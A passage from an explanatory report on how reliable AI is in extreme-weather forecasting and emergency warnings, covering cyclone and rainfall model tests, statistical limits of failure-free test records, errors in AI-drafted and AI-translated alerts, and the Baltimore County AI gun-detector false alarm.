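Record-breaking local weather is only a weak test of extrapolation if similar weather has occurred elsewhere. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues published a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically plausible but absent from the historical record. They trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on all the available data, and another without cyclones of Category 3 or above. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, report that the second version could not forecast Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

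They also trained versions on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean basin. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned about such storms from other basins.

A study of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 is consistent with the experiment with separate ocean basins. GraphCast predicted the rain well, and Zhang and colleagues write that this may have been possible because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. The Dubai study calls this translocation, to distinguish it from extrapolation. However, this was only one storm, and the good forecast could have been luck.

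Translocation may also explain why the newer ensembles can do well on local heat records even if AI models cannot extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record may resemble conditions a global model has learned from elsewhere. The tests on local records do not show how a model would handle a storm stronger than any anywhere in its training data.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested newer AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least Category 1, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each forecast began about 12 hours before the storm's first wind report and ran for 15 days. Each ensemble's score depended on how much probability it placed near the storm's actual position.

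WeatherNext 2 had a better location score than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms retained from 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. With only 41 storms, the true figure for WeatherNext 2 could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%. For the earlier storms, an older version of GenCast did better than the physics-based ensemble 68% of the time. In another benchmark, TCBench, however, a US physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles tested.

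The researchers dropped 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because too few members of at least one of the three ensembles contained the storm. Those may have been the hardest to forecast. The researchers also chose storms they knew had become hurricanes or typhoons, so the test could not measure how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

Despite better location forecasts, both AI ensembles predicted peak winds that were too weak in the short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The spread of the AI ensembles was also poorly calibrated. A county relying on such a forecast might prepare the right stretch of coast for too weak a storm.

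The AI models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in a cyclone almost as well as the reference data. This suggests they learned much of a cyclone's structure but make the whole storm too weak. Their peak winds resembled those in ERA5, which is known to underestimate cyclone winds, even though developers later trained both models on the European center's analyses, which have stronger winds. If ERA5 is the cause of this weakness, better training data could help more than a different kind of model.

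### Results by hazard

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. The papers largely agreed that AI models usually do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks. The evidence on rain was mixed, and the evidence on intensity slightly favored physics-based models. Their search excluded preprints. The table combines their findings with the other tests in this section.

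| Event | Older AI models with a single forecast | Newer AI ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Record heat and cold | Understate large records; ranking depends on the reference data | Better than the physics-based ensemble in most 2022 tests |
| Record wind | Too weak; HRES usually better | Mixed, and dependent on the model |
| Cyclone track | Usually better than physics-based models, but worse on sudden turns | Better for most storms in 2025 |
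| Cyclone peak wind | Too weak | Still too weak |
| Extreme rain | Mixed | Few direct comparisons |

Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, which suits models trained on coarse data. A cyclone's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, but its peak wind depends on a small core, and intense rain can fall from clouds much smaller than a grid cell. This may explain why newer models have improved most on heat and cyclone tracks. An agency should not treat success on those as evidence of how well the models predict floods.

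The evidence on heavy rain is less encouraging. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI weather models with rainfall observations from the Indian monsoon. All the models produced too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too many with light or moderate rain. A study of Bangladesh in Messori and colleagues' review found that GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for rainfall one to three days ahead. But for extreme rain, it had a lower critical success index and a higher false alarm ratio than the European and US physics-based models.

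Models with finer grids have done better. One regional AI model with a 6 km grid forecast extreme rain from atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) better than the European model and its own 31 km parent model. Another AI system produced 1 km rainfall maps that beat HRES over China, although both underestimated the most intense rain.

All of these are tests of rainfall. Whether a creek floods also depends on the soil, the terrain and the drains, so a county needs a separate test of the flood forecast.

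### How much a record without failures can prove

Suppose a model has caught every flood in a test. The number of floods limits what that result can prove. If the model misses each flood with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none of n floods is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

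Any higher miss rate would make a result with no misses even less likely. After 300 floods without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 floods are too few to establish that. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 6% for 50 correct maps.

The table applies the rule to a creek that floods once every five years, using the highest failure probability that each safety integrity level allows.

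| Highest miss rate allowed | Level | Floods needed without a miss | Years of floods on one creek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | SIL 1 | 30 | 150 |
| 1% | SIL 2 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

If the system misses one flood, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so 300 floods would support a limit of 1.6%, and a limit of 1% would need about 470 floods.

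The rule also assumes that the floods are independent, which they rarely are. If ten storms each flood 30 creeks, there are 300 floods, but a model that misses a storm may miss all 30 of its floods. If each storm's floods are always caught or missed together, the test contains only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. Real cases usually fall between this and full independence. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as n/[1 + (m − 1)r], where n is the total number of floods, m is the number per storm, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a storm. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 floods count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound is about 7%. The 28 cases of severe record heat in 2022 would support a bound of only about 11% even if they had been independent and a model had caught every one.

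Software testing has a similar limit. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing cannot justify confidence in the very low failure rates that some safety systems need. They asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to keep working. If every miss rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, then after n floods without a miss, the chance of catching the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). A system that has caught 300 floods without a miss therefore has only about an even chance of catching the next 300.

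Other evidence, such as a good development process or the record of similar systems, can improve those odds. Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds and concluded that none was enough to show that a system meets the most demanding targets. A good process makes faults less likely, but nobody knows precisely how much less.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a related argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The reliability target they considered was about one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. They showed that direct testing would take far too long and that statistical models predicting future failures from past ones do not solve this problem. They also rejected multiplying the low failure rates of several programs to estimate their combined failure rate, because the programs may fail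 on the same inputs.

Both papers concern much stricter targets than most warning systems could meet. US forecasters fail to warn of about three in ten tornadoes, and a few hundred tornadoes are enough to show whether a new system does substantially better. Testing is therefore worthwhile for common hazards and modest claims. It cannot support a vendor's claim that a system almost never misses. Nor can it support any precise claim about a once-in-50-years flood, because observing thirty such floods on one river would take about 1,500 years.

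The count of successes also applies only to the system and conditions tested. If the developer releases a new version, the old successes are weaker evidence because the update may have introduced new faults. Climate change also weakens this evidence because future storms may differ from those in the test.

### Evidence from other regions, past events and synthetic storms

An agency can pool floods from many creeks instead of waiting for its own to flood. If 500 creeks each flood once every five years, they produce about 100 floods a year, so three years could provide the 300 needed for a 1% bound. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) takes this approach by collecting high-impact events from different places and years. Users can compare models on all events of one type, on one region or on a single event.

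Pooling works only if the model is about equally likely to fail everywhere. If a test covers 270 floods in flat country and 30 in steep mountain valleys, and the model catches them all, the pooled bound on its miss rate is 1%, but the bound for the mountains alone is about 10%. A model that misses 5% of mountain floods would still have a 21% chance of catching all 30. A mountain county should therefore use the 10% figure unless it has good reason to think its floods resemble those in flat country. The translocation results suggest that some skill carries over between regions, but in the African rainfall tests the best kind of model depended on climate and terrain.

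Running today's model on past events can provide further evidence. This takes fairly little computing time with AI. The version of FourCastNet that Chalumeau and colleagues used needs about one minute for each 15-day forecast. But most past events are in the training data, so a good forecast of one may show only that the model learned that event.

The most direct way to test extrapolation is to retrain a model without certain events, as Sun and colleagues did, and then test it on those events. If the retrained model fails, that would show that the design depends on having similar events in its training data. Success would be encouraging, but the agency would still need to test the operational version, because it is a different model.

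Forecasts of past events can also look better than they would have been in real time. ERA5 becomes available only after a delay, so a model that starts from it uses data that no forecaster had at the time. For Typhoon Khanun in 2023, Xu and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's track error was 7.0% larger than the European model's when Pangu-Weather started from ERA5, and 18.8% larger when it started from the European center's real-time analysis. Retrospective tests should therefore use only data that would have been available when the forecast was due.

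Synthetic extreme events could supplement the historical record where it has few or no examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered version, the storm turned west toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

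Tsao and colleagues built a generative model of rainstorms over southeast Texas. Before training it, they removed the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the opening hours of each removed storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's actual duration and peak intensity.

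This result does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that a model could not extrapolate to the strongest cyclones, because the rainfall model had a much easier task. It was also instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme. The result shows that a generative model can produce realistic storms beyond its training data, but not that it can forecast when one will happen.

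Synthetic storms can help an agency find failures in a flood warning system. If the system issues no warning for a plausible storm that would flood a street, engineers have found a failure mode, even if no such storm has ever occurred. They can then investigate the cause or limit how the agency uses the system.

Passing 30,000 tests on synthetic storms would not establish a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. The 3/n rule requires test events that represent those the system will face, and nobody knows how often each synthetic storm would occur. Tsao and colleagues themselves say that generated storms should count as scenarios, not as extra years of record. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but many of the 30,000 storms may be variations on a few real ones. If an AI model generated the storms, they may also lack the same small-scale features that AI forecasts lack, and so fail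 to test the forecasting model where it is weakest.

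## Accuracy of warning messages written or translated by AI

A correct flood forecast can still leave people unprotected if the warning message gives the wrong street or time. Fidelity is the agreement between a message and its source, which may be a forecaster's decision, a radio call or a text in another language. A faithful warning gives the same hazard, place, time, degree of certainty and instructions as its source. It can use different words, and usually should if the source is full of jargon.

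A message can depart from its source in four ways. Fabrication, a form of hallucination, adds something the source does not contain. Omission leaves out something the reader needs. Distortion keeps a statement but changes its meaning or strength, for instance by turning an order into advice. Mistranslation gives the wrong meaning in another language.

### One alert checked against its source

Suppose a forecaster approves this alert: "National Weather Service: flash flooding expected on Mill Creek. People on Water Street and Low Road: move to higher ground now. Do not drive through floodwater. In effect until 9:15 p.m."

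The agency then asks an AI tool to make it easier to read, and the tool produces this: "National Weather Service: flash flooding is under way on Mill Creek. People on Water Street should prepare to move to higher ground. Do not drive through floodwater. Avoid the Oak Street bridge. In effect until 9:15 p.m."

Comparing the draft with the approved text field by field shows four errors. The draft reads well, so someone without the approved text would not notice them.

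| Field | Approved alert | AI draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flash flood on Mill Creek | Flash flood on Mill Creek | Match |
| Place | Water Street and Low Road | Water Street | Omission |
| Time | Until 9:15 p.m. | Until 9:15 p.m. | Match |
| Certainty | Expected | Under way | Distortion |
| Instructions | Move to higher ground now | Prepare to move | Distortion |
| Additions | None | Avoid the Oak Street bridge | Fabrication |

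People on Low Road would not know that the alert is for them, and people on Water Street might pack instead of leaving. The alert says the flood has already started, so some people would look out at a dry street and decide that it was wrong.

Additions, in the last row, need a separate check. A checker who looks for each item of the approved alert in the draft will find omissions and distortions but not additions. To find additions, the checker also has to look in the approved alert for each statement in the draft.

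Translation can introduce further errors. A model might turn Water Street into "Calle del Agua", which is correct Spanish but does not appear on any street sign. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) notes that a translation with missing content may still read fluently, so its users might not notice the omission.

### The case for AI drafting

People write bad alerts too. According to Grist, emergency managers tend to use jargon, leave out what they assume the public knows, and include details that distract from the danger. A few weeks after the 2017 Thomas Fire in California, heavy rain threatened to cause a mudslide in Montecito. The county told everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" it had drawn for the fire to stay alert and be prepared to leave. Most of them should have left immediately, but many thought evacuation was optional, and others did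 not want to evacuate twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people and injured more than 160.

Research suggests that most alerts are incomplete. *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, lists five things a warning should contain: its source, the hazard and its impact, the location, the recommended action and the time. Without this information, people look for more before they act, which delays their response. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the phone alerts it studied contained all five.

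*A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson's slides on the same research, gives the sample as 6,080 alerts sent between 2012 and April 2022, excluding those from the National Weather Service. About 69% were 90-character messages, which have little room for five kinds of content, and the 360-character alerts were more often complete. Length does not explain every problem, since *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) found that wildfire alerts used inconsistent terms for evacuation even within a single state.

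Many agencies also have few people to write alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that AI would probably do better than an official who last sent an alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching and a phone ringing. Dale has used AI only for practice alerts and would want to keep control of sending real ones. But an inexperienced official in a hurry may be the least able to spot a bad draft, as the faulty hurricane graphic in Alabama suggests.

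Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, demonstrated for Grist a model from EM1, a startup that has trained its software on her research. She gave it a New Mexico county's alert, which warned of flooding on the San Juan River and told people to evacuate but did not identify the sender, the flooded area or who had to leave. The revised alert named the county and left marked blanks for the flooded location, the evacuation area and the source of updates. The blanks are a good sign because the model would have had to guess those details.

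The revision still fails a strict field check. The original listed a local park as open to people, pets and recreational vehicles, but the revision omitted the vehicles. It also added advice to head for higher ground and not to walk or drive through floodwater. This advice is probably good, but the county had not given it, and someone would need to confirm that higher ground was the right destination. The revision is more complete than the original but less faithful to it, so an agency has to check for both completeness and faithfulness.

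EM1's executives say their model is already better than almost any human emergency manager, a claim that rests on the company's own tests. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none uses it to automate extreme weather alerts.

Better drafting would not necessarily have saved lives in Montecito. The county had chosen to reuse its wildfire zones and to tell people in the voluntary zone to be ready to leave. A model that faithfully rewrote that message would have kept the instruction, because changing it required someone to decide first that those residents should go.

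Research on alerts also supports giving officials a form and a list of approved statements, a simpler remedy than a language model. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) provides a common set of statements about what each hazard does and how people should protect themselves. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested standardized messages built from it. People who received one understood it better, believed it more and were more confident that they could act than people who received an ordinary alert, even a complete one.

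### Tests of AI-written warnings

*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write more than 100,000 warnings. Most of the emergencies came from archives of US public alerts and terrorist attacks. The model received a list of events for each emergency, along with official safety advice and guidelines on tone. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the warnings. They found wrong advice in five and made minor edits to another 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

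Wrong advice in 0.5% of messages is a low rate, and many human writers might have a higher one. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. At 0.5%, an agency that sent 200 such alerts a year without checking them would give wrong advice about once a year. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed factual accuracy only to a limited extent, so the 0.5% figure does not cover every wrong street or time.

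They then trained a smaller model on two kinds of emergency and tested it on a third, with and without official advice for each emergency. The advice made almost no difference to how well the model described the threat, but it improved the instructions, which suggests that a model is most likely to go wrong in the instructions. A second AI model, acting as judge, preferred the messages produced with official advice in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes. An agency that uses a model for an unfamiliar hazard should therefore supply the instructions instead of letting the model write them.

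Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, extended the work to Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. They trained one model on warnings in all five languages and compared it with the untrained version on 100 events. Overlap with reference messages, scored from 0 to 1 on a common measure, rose from 0.21 to 0.33 at the best setting. Part of the gain came from length, because the untrained model's messages were little more than half as long as the references. One native speaker per language chose among three versions of each of 50 messages, and most often preferred those generated with less randomness.

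These results show that training brings a model closer to a desired style, but not how often the model gets a fact wrong, because neither the overlap score nor the preference test measures factual errors against the source. The reference messages were also translations of AI-written English warnings, so a high overlap score partly reflects similarity to another model's writing.

### Weather warnings in other languages

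The official who approves a translated warning often cannot read it, and models translate some languages much better than others. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four families of openly available models on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages, with about 2,000 sentences in each. It scored the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. The paper's rule of thumb is that a score below 20 means substantial loss of information, and a score above 50 means the translation is suitable for communicating with the public.

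The models consistently translated out of English less well than into it, so they were less useful for conveying officials' messages to residents than for helping officials understand residents. All of them did very badly on Ganda and Tigrinya. Even for Latin American Spanish, one model scored 46.8 and another 5.6. These were fairly small models that an agency could run on its own computers, and larger commercial ones may do much better. But the range for Spanish shows that an agency cannot assume a model will translate a widely spoken language well.

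Human translation has failed too. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, many of whom spoke only Spanish. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026) reports that the local Spanish-language radio station broadcast the warning, but the literal translation failed because Spanish has no equivalent of the word "warning."

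The National Weather Service set up volunteer translation teams in 2014, which added to the work of bilingual forecasters. It started an AI translation program in 2021 and, after testing a Google system, chose the company LILT. In a nine-month pilot, forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, corrected hurricane bulletins drafted by the LILT system, which stored the approved sentences for reuse. By 2023, translating a public advisory took five to seven minutes instead of 45 minutes to an hour.

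The program also had to choose words that people from different countries would understand. San Juan's forecasters had long used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues found that Cubans and Mexicans, for instance, did not recognize it. The national model now uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta."

In the same pilot, LILT's score for word prediction accuracy rose from an estimated 65% before training to 99% in 2023. *Fine-tuning AI Language Translation Models for NWS Applications* defines this score as the percentage of the system's predicted words that a human translator accepts. The score treats all words alike, so a wrong "not" lowers it no more than a clumsy adjective does. LILT also does not calculate the score for Instant Translate, the tool that the weather service uses to translate warnings without human review. The program's lead researcher told Yoksoulian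 that accuracy scores exceed 95%. If he meant word prediction accuracy, that figure does not apply to Instant Translate.

The translation service depends on a contract as well as on software. Miami New Times (2025) reports that the agreement with LILT is worth nearly $6 million over five years, with a renewal option each spring. *National Weather Service no longer translating products* (O'Malley, 2025) reports that the weather service paused its translations in April 2025 because the contract had lapsed. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) lists the affected languages as Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. Newsday's *Translations for weather forecasts, alerts restored after pause, weather service says* reports that the agency reinstated the contract and expected to resume translations by April 28. A lapse in spring leaves people without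 translations when they may need them most, because spring is tornado season in much of the country.

The program has since grown. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, count 31 offices that deliver warnings in up to 12 languages, while the Government Accountability Office counted 36 offices. The National Hurricane Center has officially issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 hurricane season. The translation website was still experimental in 2025, when the National Weather Service asked the public for feedback on it in *Soliciting Comments through December 31, 2025 on the Experimental NWS Translation Website*.

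Each translation has a disclaimer beside it that the translation may contain omissions and errors and that the English text is the authorized version. The disclaimer may protect the agency, but it does little to help someone who cannot read English.

A correct translation can also go wrong after it leaves the agency. The weather service's systems transmit only basic Latin characters, so they cannot send Chinese characters, and Spanish phone alerts have to avoid some accented letters. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a Spanish post from the hurricane center into English and turned "marejada ciclónica", the correct term for storm surge, into "cyclonic dizziness."

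### The Waco police exercise

In July 2026, a crime-reporting app sent people in Waco, Texas, a report that a shooting had injured a police officer, but the shooting was part of a training exercise. A police spokeswoman told the television station KXXV that the app had merged traffic from the main channel and a back channel of the police radio, and that its AI had produced the report from the combined traffic.

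The app may have transcribed the radio traffic correctly, since officers in such an exercise could well have described a shooting. Nothing in the words indicated that it was an exercise, and the app lost a clue that it was one when it merged the channels. A field check of the report against the merged audio might have found no error. To prevent such mistakes, the app would need to record which channel each statement came from and withhold anything it could not confirm as a real event.

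Waco police advised residents to verify AI-generated alerts with the department or a local news source. That advice is sensible for a crime app but would be dangerous for flash-flood warnings, because people who stop to verify a warning have less time to reach higher ground.

### Free text, templates and approved phrases

A model that writes its own text can describe almost any emergency, but it can also make all four kinds of error. In a fixed template, people write the sentences in advance and leave blanks for details such as the place and time. An official or a program can still fill a blank incorrectly, but the fixed wording prevents either from adding a false report of a bridge closure. Templates work less well in an emergency that nobody anticipated, when an official may force the facts into the nearest template or have to write the message from scratch.

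Approved phrases offer more variety. *Fully automatic multi-language translation with a catalogue of phrases* (Winkler and Kuhn, 2015) describes how Switzerland has used them for its avalanche bulletin since 2012. Forecasters build each German sentence by picking one of 110 sentence patterns and filling it in from menus. Professional translators translated every option into French, Italian and English in advance, so the system assembles those versions immediately. It uses rules instead of a language model, and nobody proofreads the translations before publication.

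The options can form several trillion sentences, too many for anyone to read. The developers instead checked every option in all four languages, had translators review randomly generated sentences, and asked avalanche experts to review fictitious bulletins. They also made sure that the phrases could describe every situation from the previous 15 years that had reached the highest danger level.

The system cut the time between the last change to the German text and publication in all four languages from about an hour to a few minutes. None of Switzerland's seven avalanche forecasters reported a major limitation after two winters. In a blind survey, 204 readers could tell the new bulletins from the old, manually written ones only 55% of the time on average, little better than guessing.

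Forecasters found it hard to locate the right sentence under time pressure. They also made some mistakes when copying sentences from old bulletins. The German word "diese" can refer to either avalanches or snow drifts, but Italian needs a different pronoun for each, so a copied sentence could be correct in German but wrong in Italian. If a forecaster chooses the wrong danger level, the error will also appear in three more languages, even though the translation is accurate.

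*Evaluating the fully automatic multi-language translation of the Swiss avalanche bulletin* (2014) concludes that the method works best for topics that need only a small part of a language. The avalanche catalogue contains just 757 different German words. Flash-flood warnings repeat much of the same content and would probably suit the method, but a warning about a chemical leak during a dam failure would not.

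An agency could combine the methods by having a language model suggest approved phrases while ordinary software copies the street names and times from the forecaster's record. The model could still choose the wrong phrase, but it could not invent a street name. Free text would remain available for unusual emergencies, when a person would have to make the full field check.

### Errors that automatic checks miss

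Scores that measure overlap with a reference text are poor at finding dangerous errors. The approved Mill Creek alert has 31 words. A version that changed only "p.m." to "a.m." would match 30 of them, or 97%, while a faithful rewrite in plainer words would score much lower.

The weather service found similar problems with BLEU, a standard overlap score. It now relies mainly on BLEU and COMET, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. Because Instant Translate has no score of its own, a second model translates each warning back into English, and software compares the result with the original. This lets staff who don't know the other language look for errors.

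Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues use the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook" as an example. The machine's Spanish translation was identical to the preferred human one, but when translated back into English it became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and got a BLEU score of 6.6 out of 100, well inside the range for a bad translation. The French translation differed from the human one and became "Tropical weather forecast," which changed an outlook into a forecast. Even so, its COMET score was 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the Spanish. The researchers chose the example to show how the scores behave, and BLEU is unreliable for such short phrases.

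Translating back can also conceal an error. "Calle del Agua" would probably return as "Water Street", and the check would find a perfect match.

AI models used as judges also have limits. In *CrisiText*, a model agreed with human reviewers 83% of the time about which message was better. Ticona and Anastasopoulos had a model rate the urgency of the same scenarios in different languages. Human ratings stayed consistent across languages, but the model's ratings for one scenario ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

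Simple software can detect some translation errors better than any of these scores. It can check that every street name, number and time in the approved alert appears unchanged in the translation, which would catch both "9:15 a.m." and "Calle del Agua." It would not catch the change from "move to higher ground now" to "prepare to move", because neither phrase contains a name or number.

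## Human review, fallback systems and independent checks

Agencies usually cover gaps in automatic checks by adding another safeguard, most often a person who approves the output. Some keep a simpler system in reserve or run a second model alongside the first. How much each safeguard helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the system it backs up.

### Independence and common-cause failure

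Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Suppose a flood model misses 1 event in 100, and a reviewer who studies the same storms overlooks 1 in 20. If they are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.05 of events, or 1 in 2,000. But the floods that the model misses may also be hard for the reviewer to spot, perhaps because no radar covers the valley. If the reviewer overlooks 60% of those floods, both miss 0.01 × 0.6 of events, or 6 in 1,000. That is fewer than the 10 in 1,000 that the model misses alone, but 12 times as many as if the two were independent.

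Testing the reviewer alone would not reveal the problem, because someone who overlooks 60% of the model's misses and about 4.4% of other events still overlooks 5% overall. The agency has to test the reviewer on the model's misses, and even 1,000 floods would include only about ten misses.

Common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason, such as a power cut, a bad data feed or a misleading procedure. Engineers often estimate it with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that also disable its partner. If two similar components each fail with probability p, then

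P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose two water-level sensors each fail in 1% of floods, and 10% of those failures come from debris that blocks both. The chance that both fail in a flood is about 1 in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Debris causes more than nine tenths of these double failures. A third sensor on the same post would therefore add little protection, and the county would do better to move one of the two upstream.

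Different designs can also fail in the same cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program from one specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some cases were harder than others, and programmers working separately got the same ones wrong.

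### The Baltimore County gun alert

On October 20, 2025, three officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly dismissed an alert from a school's AI gun detector within two minutes, but armed police still went to the school.

Omnilert's detector searches school security camera footage for objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who forward the credible ones to the school district. District safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and they should call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

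Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
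| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found only the empty bag. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that officers detained Allen and his three friends and searched one of the four, but the students allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

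The first human check had already failed by 7:04, but the second, by the district and police reviewers, worked. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's monitoring team made the first check and verified the image as a possible gun. A company spokesman said that the object still looks like a gun to most people, even those who know it isn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

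The cancellation failed to stop the police response. The Banner reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, then paused and enlarged the picture. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

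The reviewers could not stop her call, because the alert reached her phone whether or not they validated it, and she could then contact the police without going through the review. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. By the time the first officer set out, the canceled alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

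Staff may also not have known the procedure. A district spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by going to the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should deal with the central safety office. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs.

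Sending the alert to 15 people created more chances for this kind of mistake. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly passing any given canceled alert to the police. The chance that at least one of 5,000 canceled alerts reaches the police is then about 53% with 15 recipients and about 14% with three. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

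### The lawsuit and the disputed figures

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on their claims. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says on its page *Omnilert* that the complaint alleges the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports a further allegation that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns.

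The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the principal told the inspector general that she had not seen it. If she overlooked it, the district needs to make cancellations impossible to miss, whereas an override calls for a rule about who may do that. Omnilert had earlier maintained that its system operated as designed. After the lawsuit, it told the station that it was sorry for what the students went through and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

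The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. According to the inspector general's figures, which Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it then forwarded required a call to the police. Of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would therefore reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. Not all of the other alerts were errors, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

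When guns are rare, usually only a small share of alerts are real threats, as the earlier base-rate example showed. But if scores like 90% are common among the forwarded alerts, those scores are badly calibrated, and a principal who sees one may think there is a 90% chance that the threat is real. Reviewers need to know how often past alerts with the same score turned out to be real.

Allen's family also suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, noting that the software considers objects and movement, not a person's race. But a system that doesn't use race as an input could still raise more false alarms for students with darker skin, and checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather questioned the human decisions as well, asking whether the principal would have alerted authorities if the students had been white.

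The district responded mainly with retraining and reminders. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would probably do more than training, because they would work even if a principal forgot the procedure while believing that someone on campus had a gun.

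### Reviewing alerts does not find misses

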